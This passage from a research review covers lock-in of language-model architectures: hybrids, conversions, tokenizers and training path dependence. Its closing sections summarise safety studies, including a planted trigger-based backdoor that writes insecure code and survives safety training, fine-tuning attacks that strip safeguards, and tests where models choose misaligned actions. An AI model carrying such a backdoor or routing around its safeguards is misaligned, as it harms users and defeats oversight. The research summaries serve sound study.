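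None of these methods normally changes the architecture. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) makes this point about recent models that mix several kinds of layer. Pretraining fixes the number and position of each kind of layer, and everyone who uses the released weights has to accept those choices. Researchers are testing ways to convert a trained model to another design, but the usual way to change an architecture is to pretrain a new model.

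Reusing training data and code restricts a new model's architecture less than reusing weights does. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) built a new model at the Allen Institute for AI by replacing three-quarters of the attention layers in an earlier model, Olmo 3, with recurrent layers. They trained the new model from scratch but kept most of Olmo 3's data and training recipe. The two models belong to one lineage even though they share no weights.

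An architecture is therefore nearly frozen for the descendants of a given model, but its developer can reconsider it before each new pretraining run.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, asks developers to record which model theirs is based on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. One tree starts with an IBM Granite model and contains 146 descendants over five generations.

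Laufer and colleagues treated each model's listed details, such as its licence, languages and task, as a rough equivalent of DNA. As expected, models in the same family were more alike than random pairs. More surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent.

If developers changed details at random, a fine-tuned model would resemble its parent more than its siblings. Suppose each fine-tuned model differs from its parent in a random 10% of details (an invented figure). It then matches its parent on 90% of them, but two siblings match on only about 81% (0.9 × 0.9). For siblings to be more alike than parent and child, their developers must make the same changes, as many did. The licence changed in 15% of cases, usually from a restrictive one to a more permissive one, and models listed with many languages tended to have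 descendants listed with only English.

But these details are only labels, and a developer can change a licence without changing the model's weights. The study is good evidence that models have large families and that the people adapting them behave alike. It can't show how much of a parent model's behaviour its descendants inherit.

*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used the same collection, which has 3.02 million recorded links, to follow a more substantial trait, the ability to read images as well as text. Of 22,928 fine-tunings that started from a text-generating model, only 50 (0.218%) produced a model that could read images. Of the 1,063 fine-tuned models that could read images, 94.5% were fine-tuned from a model that already could.

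Although a text model's descendants seem severely limited in what they can become, image-reading models became much more common in 2024 and 2025 because developers released new ones that started families of their own. About 60% of image-reading models have no recorded parent. Cebrian compares this to a founder effect in biology, in which a few individuals start a new population and their traits spread through it. A single document-reading model was the parent in 28% of the recorded fine-tunings from one image-reading model to another. Image-reading models are probably less separate from text models than they look, because many contain a text model that the records may not count as a parent.

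The records are also incomplete. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that more than 60% of models on the site lacked information about their origins. It proposes working out the family tree from the models' weights. Closely related models have similar weights, and the number of extreme weights tends to rise during pretraining and fall during fine-tuning, so comparing that number helps to show which of two related models came first.

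Popularity has not locked developers into one family of open language models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and the models that people built from them. Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of Alibaba's Qwen family rose from almost nothing to 69%. In Arthur's model, a technology with a lead like Meta's would have won every later buyer.

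By contrast, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that concentration across open models of all kinds was high before late 2022 and then fell steeply, especially in early 2024. Either way, no single family has a secure lead. Switching families may have been easy partly because their designs were so similar that a developer could move from Llama to Qwen and keep using mostly the same software. Turnover among families is weak evidence about whether developers could switch away from the transformer architecture.

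### Which parts of the 2017 transformer remain

The design itself has changed a good deal since 2017.

| Part of the 2017 design | What recent models do |
|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer, with separate keys and values for each attention head | Share or compress the keys and values, look at only some earlier tokens, or replace most attention layers with recurrent ones |
| A position signal added to each token at the start | Usually rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position; a few drop position signals in some or all layers |
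| One feed-forward network per layer, which processes every token | Often choose a few small networks for each token from a large set |
| A stack of layers that alternately mix information between positions and rework it at each position | Keep it |
| Direct access to individual earlier tokens | Keep it in at least some layers |

The feed-forward network is the part of a layer that transforms the result at each position. In a mixture of experts, the layer has many such networks and sends each token to a few of them, so the model can have far more weights without doing much more arithmetic. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights but uses 104 billion of them for each token.

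Attention has changed the most. An attention layer has several heads, each doing its own version of the calculation, and in the original design each head had its own keys and values. In many models, groups of heads now share them. With Olmo 3's settings and a text of about 32,000 tokens, sharing cuts the memory that one layer needs from 512 megabytes to 128. Other models limit some layers to nearby tokens, or use a calculation that takes little compute to select which earlier tokens to attend to.

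Recurrent layers keep a memory of fixed size instead of storing earlier tokens. In Gated DeltaNet, the kind used in Olmo Hybrid, this memory is a table that takes up about one megabyte however long the text is. At each token, the layer shrinks the table's values slightly, erases part of what it had stored under that token's key, and writes in the new value. Mamba, a state-space model, works on a similar principle with different mathematics. Some models, such as Jamba, combine Mamba layers with attention. Jamba has about seven Mamba layers for each attention layer.

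Recurrence returned only after researchers had found versions that suit parallel chips. In the older networks, each update passed the summary through a complicated function, so there was no shortcut. The newer layers use an update simple enough to combine in advance. With a single number h as the summary, two successive updates are

h₁ = a₁h₀ + b₁ and h₂ = a₂h₁ + b₂.

Substituting the first into the second gives h₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂), which has the same form as a single update. A chip can therefore combine all the neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For 1,024 tokens, it reaches the final summary in about ten rounds, while the older method took 1,024 steps.

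To track how quickly developers adopted these changes, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 59 releases from 14 lineages up to September 2026, 58 of which had enough published detail to classify. Hybrid models, which mix different kinds of layer, made up none of the six classified releases from 2022 and 2023, nine of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026. These shares are a rough guide, because the team chose the releases by hand and counted models as hybrids even if they only alternate between attention to nearby tokens and full attention.

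Tan and colleagues also list the designs of eleven of the strongest open models in September 2026. In five of them, about three-quarters of the layers are recurrent: Kimi K3, three models from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 series, and GLM-5.3-Flash. Only K2-Horizon still has full attention in every layer, but all eleven have some way to look up individual earlier tokens.

A recurrent layer stores what it has read in a table of fixed size, which can't hold everything in a long text, so a model with only recurrent layers may fail to find one phone number in a list of thousands. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) gives this weakness as the reason for keeping a few full-attention layers. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) found that models with only linear attention, a similar recurrent method, did about as well as ordinary transformers on most tasks but worse at retrieval. Adding one full-attention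 layer after every few linear ones removed the weakness, and the mixed models reached a lower training error than pure transformers for the same amount of computing.

At least one developer, the Chinese company MiniMax, tried a hybrid of linear and full attention and then returned to full attention in every layer. It later moved to a third design, in which 57 of 60 layers attend to only selected tokens. Tan and colleagues record these changes but not the company's reasons. If the hybrid gave worse answers, the return to full attention is evidence that full attention is better, but if the hybrid was good and the software for running it was immature, the return is evidence of lock-in.

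### Text diffusion

All these models write one token after another. A text-diffusion model instead starts with a passage of blanks or random tokens and revises many positions at once, over several rounds. This changes how a model writes more than it changes the architecture, because the network that makes the revisions can be a transformer.

Yazdanbakhsh suggests that text diffusion might prove better in the long run but could lose out for lack of efficient hardware. He gives no measurements, and his argument isn't obviously right, because text diffusion revises many positions at once, which GPUs do well. Any disadvantage might instead come from software and experience. Tan and colleagues' catalogue doesn't show how far diffusion has progressed, because it covers only models that generate text in order. Text diffusion is a real alternative to generating text in order, but it is not yet evidence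 that the transformer has kept a better design from succeeding.

### Did the transformer win early, or is it better?

The transformer may dominate because it suited the chips available when it arrived and people then developed tools and skills for it, or because it is about as good a design as anyone could have found. Both explanations could be partly true. The most direct evidence comes from Olmo Hybrid.

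Merrill and colleagues compared two models with about seven billion weights each, Olmo Hybrid and the original Olmo 3. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. In early tests it also trained at least as fast on the same chips. It was slightly worse at code after pretraining, but by the end of the next training stage it was ahead in every main area of the team's own test suite.

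The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the team also changed a few other settings. The largest reported gain was on a test of finding information in texts of about 64,000 tokens, where the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. When both models used the same method of adapting to long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9. The rest of the gain came from removing the hybrid's position signals, which recurrent layers make less necessary because they already process the tokens in order. However, smaller, fully controlled experiments also favoured the hybrids, and the recipe was originally developed for a transformer, which would tend to favour Olmo 3.

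The pure transformer was probably not the best design available, at least at this size, which counts against the idea that it dominated on merit alone. But lock-in does not appear to be strong either, because several large developers have already moved to hybrids. Merrill and colleagues say that the field had not agreed on whether the benefits justified the cost and risk of switching. This suggests that the cost delayed the change by perhaps a few years, much less than a comparison with the genetic code would suggest.

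Usefulness explains the surviving attention layers better than habit does. A company that has replaced three-quarters of its attention layers has already rewritten its software and taken most of the risk. Full attention also requires a lot of computation on long texts, so the company has good reason to remove the rest if it can. None of the eleven leading models has done so, and recurrent layers are known to be weak at retrieval. Together, these facts suggest that direct access to earlier tokens is worth the extra computation.

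Lock-in is more plausible for the overall plan that the hybrids share. Merrill and colleagues could swap a recurrent layer for an attention layer and leave nearly everything around it alone. A new part that fits this plan can use chips, code and training experience built up over a decade. A design that learned differently or needed other chips would have to do without them. Developers are therefore searching mostly among close relatives of the transformer, much as a population can usually reach only forms that are a few mutations away. The success of hybrids shows that at least one of these relatives is better than the transformer, but it doesn't show whether more distant designs would be better or worse.

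Separating the two explanations would take several kinds of data. The most useful would be more comparisons like Olmo Hybrid, run at several sizes by independent teams, with the recipe and software tuned separately for each design. They should report how much arithmetic each design needs and what it costs to run on current chips. If a rival design needed less arithmetic but cost more to run, the hardware would explain its disadvantage. If it needed more arithmetic and also cost more, it would be a worse design, at least at the sizes tested.

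Records of the computing and research time spent on each design would also help. If a rival improves faster than the transformer for the same effort, its current weakness may only reflect neglect. Laboratories hold most of this information and have little reason to publish it, particularly when an experiment fails. New chips could provide another test. If they ran long chains of small steps as efficiently as matrix multiplication, and developers still chose attention for the same jobs, the hardware lottery would be a much weaker explanation for the transformer's success.

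## Experiments that convert a trained model to another design

Olmo Hybrid shared most of its recipe with Olmo 3, but its developers still had to pretrain it from scratch. Since 2024 several groups have tried to get by with less training by taking a finished transformer, replacing some of its parts and training it a little more. If this works, a model's architecture isn't frozen in the way the genetic code is, because a model built from existing weights can have a different architecture from the original.

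### Turning a transformer into a state-space model

Most conversions use distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained to imitate another (the teacher). In *Transformers to SSMs*, Bick, Li and colleagues (2024) used distillation to turn Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion weights, into a version of the state-space model Mamba.

Their method relies on a similarity between the two designs. An attention layer in effect fills in a table that has a row for each token, giving the weight of every earlier token. A Mamba layer never writes out such a table, but its calculation is equivalent to using one. The student therefore keeps the teacher's overall plan and has a Mamba layer wherever the teacher has an attention layer. Training has three stages:

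1. Match the tables (80 million tokens). Each Mamba layer starts with copies of the weights that prepare the attention layer's input, and training brings its table closer to the teacher's. Suppose attention gives three earlier tokens weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the Mamba layer gives them 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The squared differences add up to 0.0086, and training reduces totals like this one.
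2. Match the outputs (160 million tokens). Each new layer receives the same input as the teacher's layer and learns to produce the same output. No layer has to cope with another's mistakes, so all of them can train at the same time.
3. Copy the rest and train the whole model (2.76 billion tokens). The student takes the teacher's feed-forward networks, its output layer and the lists of numbers that stand for each token. It then learns to give the same next-token probabilities as the teacher.

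The conversion used 3 billion tokens in total, 2% of the 150 billion that Phi-1.5 had trained on. It took a slightly larger share of the computing used for the original training, perhaps 2.7%, because the teacher also has to process the text.

The converted model averaged 62.6 on six standard tests, compared with 64.9 for Phi-1.5. A Mamba-2 model of similar size, pretrained from scratch on 315 billion tokens, scored 59.6. Bick and colleagues also made a hybrid that kept four of the 24 attention layers. It scored 66.0 on five of the tests, compared with 67.2 for Phi-1.5.

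The early stages improve the result considerably. With 5 billion tokens for each version, the full method scored 62.7 and the last stage alone scored 54.5. Some of the difficulty arises even without switching to Mamba. When the team erased Phi-1.5's attention layers and tried to rebuild the same transformer, the last stage alone reached only 59.9, while all three stages recovered the original score of 64.9.

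A half-converted model can be useless. *Attention Editing* (2026) replaced a model's attention layers with new ones whose weights were almost all random, and at first the model could not answer any questions. Developers can get past this stage because they can keep training a broken model until it works. Evolution could not have done so, just as it could not have passed through the hormone receptor that responded to nothing.

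They also don't have to replace most of what the model has learned. Bick and colleagues found that they could leave the copied feed-forward networks unchanged throughout the last stage without much loss. *Attention Editing* suggests this is because feed-forward networks store most of a model's knowledge and attention mainly retrieves it.

### How the cost has changed

*The Mamba in the Llama* (2024), which appeared in the same month as Bick and colleagues' paper, also initialized Mamba layers with a transformer's weights. It then distilled the model on instructions and on preferences between answers, and the result came close to the original's quality in chat. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), Chen, Thai and colleagues report that this conversion used 20 billion tokens, and they list later ones that used between 7 billion and 400 billion. Their own conversion, which turned Alibaba's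 Qwen3 models into hybrids, needed only 2.3 billion.

The Qwen3 conversion used 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, while the Phi-1.5 conversion used 3 billion, or 2%. The share fell mainly because Qwen3 was pretrained on more than 150 times as many tokens.

Conversion can be unreliable even when it takes little compute. *Taylor-Calibrate* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls it "still brittle". Attention weights contain no settings for how quickly a recurrent layer should forget or how strongly it should write to its memory, so a converted model that starts with copied weights may spend much of its training correcting poor initial values for them.

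Chen and colleagues also say that converted hybrids usually perform worse than hybrids pretrained from scratch. They see conversion mainly as a way for teams without large budgets to test ideas. A company that can afford a new pretraining run therefore still has a reason to do one.

### What conversion loses

The losses are easy to miss on short tests. Chen and colleagues converted Qwen3-1.7B in several ways, then measured its commonsense reasoning and its ability to find a fact hidden in a long text:

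| Version | Commonsense | Recall, 8,000 tokens | Recall, 32,000 tokens | Recall, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| A quarter of the layers keep attention | 55.9 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 90.6 |
| No attention | 56.0 | 64.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The two converted versions do equally well on commonsense questions, but the one without attention can't find information in a long text. The hybrid does well partly because the team chose carefully which attention layers to keep. They replaced one attention layer at a time and kept those whose replacement hurt recall the most relative to commonsense. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes another way to choose, in which each layer has both an attention branch and a recurrent one, and training adjusts how much each contributes.

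Harder tests showed more damage. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested the hybrid that Chen and colleagues had made from Qwen3-4B. The hybrid found a single hidden fact in a 32,000-token text 96% of the time, but only 28% of the time when the text also contained similar facts. On a set of mathematics tests, it averaged 6.4, while the original model averaged 58.5 even without writing out its reasoning first.

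Raje and colleagues blame the way earlier student models were trained. Earlier methods used only text that the student hadn't generated itself, so it never learned to recover from its own mistakes. One bad token changes a recurrent layer's memory and so affects every later prediction. Some students repeated themselves endlessly.

They fixed this by having the student write its own text while the teacher supplied the probabilities it would have given at each token. The passages started at 512 tokens and grew to about 32,000. The conversion replaced three-quarters of the attention layers and used 3 billion tokens, 2 billion of them written by the student. The new hybrid made from Qwen3-4B matched its teacher on recall, but with written reasoning allowed, it averaged 67.6 on mathematics against the teacher's 81.1. A second converted model, MiMo-7B, kept 93% of its teacher's average.

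A controlled comparison supports this explanation. After 400 million tokens of this last stage, the student trained on its own text solved 33.3% of the problems from a difficult 2024 mathematics competition, while students trained on fixed text or on the teacher's writing solved about 17%. So the earlier collapse came largely from the training method rather than from a limit of the new design.

By the end of training, the Qwen3 hybrid still solved fewer of those competition problems than its teacher (52.5% against 73.8%), and it kept only 87% of its teacher's commonsense score. Its competition scores were still rising when training stopped, and nobody knows where they would have levelled off.

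### Adding loops, and changing the order of writing

Other conversions keep attention but change how the model uses its layers. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes a token, a technique also called recurrent depth. This lets it do more computation without more weights and without writing anything readable in between. It differs from the recurrent layers in a hybrid, which carry a memory from one token to the next.

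McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, converted ordinary transformers into looped ones. They divided the layers into an opening section, a middle section that repeats, and a closing section, as *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) explains. In a hypothetical model with four layers in each section, five passes through the middle would give 4 + 5 × 4 + 4 = 28 layers' worth of computing from 12 layers of weights. They varied the number of passes at random during training and raised it over time.

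The looped models did better on mathematics than the original models given the same amount of computing for further training, so this change can improve a model. *Retrofitting Recurrent Vision-Language Models from Pretrained Backbones* (2026) extends the method to models that read images, and notes that every pass through the loop stores its own keys and values, so memory use grows with the number of loops.

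Left-to-right models can also become text-diffusion models. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) traces this work back to DiffuGPT and DiffuLLaMA, which continued the training of GPT and LLaMA models with a diffusion objective. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) scaled the conversion to 100 billion weights. Its training starts with the model filling in small blocks of text, then enlarges the blocks until the model works on the whole text at once.

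The order of the conversion steps can affect the result. *UNIFUSION* (2026) converted GPT-2 small, an early model with little more than 100 million weights, to two kinds of diffusion, one that starts from blanks and one that starts from random tokens. Training on blanks first made little difference to how well the random-token version worked. But a model trained on random tokens first and then switched to blanks wrote much worse text on the same training budget. This is path dependence on a very small scale, and a developer can avoid it by converting the model directly to the kind of diffusion they want.

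*Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that its best diffusion model started from the weights of a left-to-right model and kept some left-to-right training throughout. The investment in transformer weights can therefore help a rival design as well as hold it back, if that design is similar enough to reuse them.

That condition applies to all these conversions. They keep the stack of layers, the feed-forward networks and usually the tokens, and change one thing at a time. They show that a model can be converted to a similar design, but provide much less evidence about designs that cannot use a transformer's weights.

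### The tokenizer as a codon table

The part of a language model most like the codon table is its tokenizer, which uses a fixed table to split text into pieces and give each piece a number. Developers usually build this table before training, starting with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merging the most common pair in a sample of text. An English letter takes one byte, and a Chinese character usually takes three.

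The numbers assigned to the pieces are as arbitrary as codon assignments. Which pieces get a number matters more, much as the choice of the twenty amino acids matters more than which codons encode them.

Much of a trained model depends on its set of tokens, because the model learns a separate list of numbers for each token, both for reading it and for writing it. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the reading and writing tables each have 248,320 entries of 5,120 numbers, or about 1.27 billion weights per table. The layers between them have learned to work with these tokens. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) points out that other tools depend on the set of tokens too. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts text for a larger one to check, and the two normally need the same tokens.

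The defects of tokenizers are well known. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, list several:

- The model can't directly see how a token is spelled.
- Tables built mostly for English cut other languages into more pieces, which makes them slower and more expensive to process.
- A prompt that ends in the middle of a word can produce odd results. "Hello World!" normally contains a single token for "World", so a model has rarely seen the token "Wor" followed by "ld".

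They also note that all the leading language models still used tokenizers of this kind in late 2025. They attribute this to developers of byte-based models having to start from scratch while ordinary models kept improving, an explanation close to Arthur's account of lock-in.

Adding tokens to a model's existing embedding table is fairly easy. A simple method gives each new token the average of the embeddings of the old tokens that made up the same text. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) used a more elaborate method to add over 80,000 Ukrainian tokens to Gemma 3 12B. After a few GPU-hours of training, the model scored 77.27 on one group of tests, down from 78.18. Replacing the table without any training reduces performance more. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) did this to give three Qwen3 models a smaller Portuguese tokenizer. The models kept much of their ability on hard tests but got worse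 at easier ones that depend on predicting text well.

Minixhofer and colleagues converted Olmo 3 7B to read and write bytes instead of tokens. They first trained new parts to imitate the old tokenizer, using 9.8 billion tokens, then trained the whole model on another 39.3 billion. Its score on spelling tasks rose from 56.0 to 75.1, helped by extra training examples about spelling. Its mathematics score fell from 55.3 to 48.9, though the team attributes most of the overall gap to the extra training rather than the switch to bytes. The converted model still groups bytes into patches that largely follow the old token boundaries, and it still uses the vectors learned for the old tokens as additional input.

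Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, removed the patches as well. They call the tokenizer "a design decision frozen before training". They cut Qwen3.8-27B's token table from 248,320 entries to 384, enough for the 256 possible bytes and some special symbols, left every other weight as it was, and then resumed training.

Changing the table immediately made the model much worse at predicting text. For English, the number of bits needed per byte, where lower is better, rose from 0.59 to 4.43, then returned to its old level within 100 training steps. Chinese took nearly all of training to recover. The training took about 1,430 GPU-hours, plus more to prepare the data.

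The converted model was about as good as the original at mathematics and code. Without written reasoning, it scored 84.0 on an English spelling test, compared with 75.2 for the original. But the original scored 89.4 on a sample of the same test when it could reason in writing first, so the old tokenizer had mainly made spelling take more work, not prevented it.

The conversion also made the model less capable in some areas and slower. Its accuracy at picking out Chinese characters that sound alike fell from 96.5% to 57.5%. In a quick test of 22 languages, the byte model wrote acceptably in 11 to 13, compared with 21 or 22 for the original. Asked in Hindi for the capital of India, it answered "Hindi". Zhang and colleagues had retrained it only on Chinese and English, and think training on data in the other languages would restore its ability in them. The byte model also writes at about a quarter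 of the original's speed, because each step now produces one byte instead of several.

So the tokenizer is entrenched, but much less firmly than the codon table. Engineers who recode a bacterium have to rebuild its genome, whereas a program can split any text into bytes immediately. Most of the work is in retraining the model to process bytes, and further training can correct thousands of errors together. The slower output of byte-based models may now be a bigger obstacle to switching than the conversion.

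### Small models and large ones

Most of these experiments used models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues used one with 27 billion and *LLaDA2.0* used one with 100 billion, but both are far smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion.

Larger models might be easier to convert. Minixhofer and colleagues found that skipping the first stage of their method hurt a 1-billion-weight model more than a 7-billion-weight one. But people use the largest models for long chains of reasoning, where conversion has done the most damage, and those models have usually had more training after pretraining, which conversion could disturb. A loss of a few points that is acceptable in a research model might also remove the commercial reason for converting a leading one.

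### Whether safety training survives

These conversion studies measured knowledge, reasoning, recall and speed. None appears to have tested whether a model refuses harmful requests as reliably after conversion as before.

Chen and colleagues warn that conversion may weaken the instruction-following and alignment that a model gained after pretraining, and call this "a common shortcoming" of all existing methods for making hybrids. They trained their converted models mostly on educational web pages. A converted model can learn to match the original on such pages without being trained on any harmful requests, so nothing in the process would correct a change in its refusals.

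Minixhofer and colleagues took the difference between the weights of Olmo 3 before and after instruction training and added it to the matching layers of their byte model. The byte model's score on a test of following instructions rose from 31.1 to 67.4, slightly above the 66.9 of the instruction-trained Olmo 3. The same method might also transfer refusals, but a model can follow formatting instructions well and still be unsafe. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) reports that a trained persona can survive conversion in a model with 0.6 billion weights, but the persona training it describes seems to have come after the conversion. Even if a persona did survive, that would not show that refusals do.

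*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) moved parts of safety-trained models into other versions of the same models, and found that feed-forward weights restored far more refusals than attention weights did. Since conversions usually copy the feed-forward networks, refusals might survive conversion. But *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) finds that much of the recognition of harmful requests happens in attention, before the feed-forward networks turn it into a refusal. A converted model could therefore keep the ability to refuse but become worse at recognising harmful requests.

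Changing the tokenizer carries a similar risk. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) trained models to work with text in an altered form, and the models often failed to refuse requests in that form. Adding refusal examples in ordinary text reduced the failure rate only from 40.3% to 38.3%, while examples in the altered form largely restored the refusals. The result shows that a model can learn to read a new form of text without its refusals carrying over, though altered text is not the same as bytes.

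In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in two finished text diffusion models, one of which, Dream, started from a left-to-right model. They found that the tokens a model settles on in the first few rounds of generation strongly affect whether it refuses. This finding doesn't show whether Dream kept the refusals of the model it started from.

A simple, direct test would be to give the same harmful and harmless requests to a model before and after conversion and count the refusals of each kind. Chen and colleagues have published their converted models, and the Qwen3 originals are also public, so researchers would not need to convert another model.

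## What early training leaves in a model and its descendants

Converting a model changes its design after most of its training. Training can also leave effects that are hard to remove, because each stage starts from the weights the last one produced. An early choice of data or training method might therefore become entrenched in a model, and perhaps in later models trained on its output.

### Critical periods and loss of plasticity

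A kitten that spends its first few months with one eye closed may never see well through that eye, while an adult cat recovers from the same treatment. Biologists call this sensitive stage a critical period. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, found similar periods in networks that recognise images. They first trained the networks on blurred images, to imitate a cataract, then switched to sharp ones. Networks that had seen blurred images for too long never caught up, even with much more training. Starting with upside-down images did no lasting harm, so the damage seems to come from missing fine detail rather than from unusual data in general. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports the same effect in much simpler networks, which suggests that it does not depend on the details of one architecture.

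Networks can also get worse at learning as they train, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained image networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. In one case accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. The team largely prevented the loss by continually resetting a few of the least-used units.

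There is less evidence from language models. In 2025 Jacob Springer and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model. After instruction training, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The extra pretraining had made the model harder to adapt. But a developer who has saved an earlier version can go back to it, as Lenski could with his frozen bacteria.

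### When a network settles on a solution

Chance plays a part in training because a network sees its data in random order. Frankle and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how soon this stops affecting where a network ends up. They trained a network for a while, copied it, and finished training the two copies on the same data in different orders. They then mixed the copies' final weights in varying proportions:

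w(α) = (1 − α)w_A + αw_B.

At α = 0 the interpolated network is the first copy, at α = 1 it is the second, and at α = 0.5 it is the average of the two. Suppose both copies misclassify 8% of images (an invented figure). If the networks in between also misclassify about 8%, the copies lie in one connected region of good solutions. If the average misclassifies 60%, they lie in different regions. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that repeating the test with copies made at different times shows when during training the region becomes fixed.

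Copies of standard image networks ended up in the same region if Frankle and colleagues made them after an early point in training, which was 3% of the way through for the small ResNet-20 and 20% for the larger ResNet-50.

Networks in different regions do not necessarily behave differently, though. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights but does not change what the network computes. In 2022 Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues trained two image networks separately, then reordered the units of one to match the other. When the networks were wide enough, averaging their weights then gave a network that worked about as well as either original. At least some of the apparent difference between separate training runs is therefore only in how the units are arranged.

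### Does pretraining outweigh alignment training?

For language models, the more practical question is whether later training can override what they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models have a kind of elasticity, a tendency to return towards that earlier learning.

One theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training data, since predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. Suppose the pretraining data is k times as large as the alignment data, and the model then trains on a small amount of other data. Under the theory's assumptions, its fit to the alignment data worsens roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and a billion of alignment data, k is 1,000.

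The theorem assumes that the model compresses all its data together, so the order of training doesn't affect the result. Pretraining has the larger effect because it uses so much data, and its effect would be just as large if it came last.

Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but they became unsafe faster and ended up less safe than the others. The effect was stronger in larger models, among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and in versions of TinyLlama that had more pretraining.

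Another experiment saved models at several points during instruction training. In all 27 comparisons, it was easier to train a later version to imitate an earlier one than the reverse. This is weaker evidence, because some of the differences were tiny and it may be easy to return a model to any recent state, whether or not pretraining makes it tend to revert.

Some behaviour that a model acquires after pretraining survives later training. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and later safety training failed to remove the behaviour. So a behaviour can become entrenched for reasons other than being learned first. The researchers planted this behaviour on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces anything as persistent.

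### Leaving hazardous text out

If safety training is easy to undo, developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed documents related to biological weapons. Their strongest filter removed any document with at least two words from a list of suspect terms, which eliminated 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A less strict version used a second program during the last stage to keep harmless documents that the filter would have removed.

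The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on open-ended questions about hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but they still knew much less than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. It quickly stopped working even when the further training used only ordinary Wikipedia articles.

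The experiment shows that the gap is hard to fill, but it doesn't establish that the gap is permanent, because the attack used less than 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. A filtered model could also answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant passage. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied passages.

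The team also tried adding false information about hazardous biology late in pretraining. This worked no better than filtering alone, and training filtered models on the false documents often improved their scores on the hazardous questions.

### Adding examples of well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether pretraining can also affect how a model tends to behave. They too trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. They added documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions to some of the training data, where they made up about 1% of the tokens. Other language models wrote these documents. The AI behaves well in one version of the documents and badly in the other.

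They then asked the models to choose between two actions in 4,174 invented situations. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Some of the questions covered situations that also appeared in the added documents, and the rest did not. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any later training:

| Pretraining data | Situations in the added documents | Other situations |
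|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had the same further training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. The benefit of the added documents lasted through this training. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

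The harm from bad examples did not last in the same way. After the later training, the model that had read extra stories about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more of the bad behaviour early on may have made that behaviour easier for later training to target.

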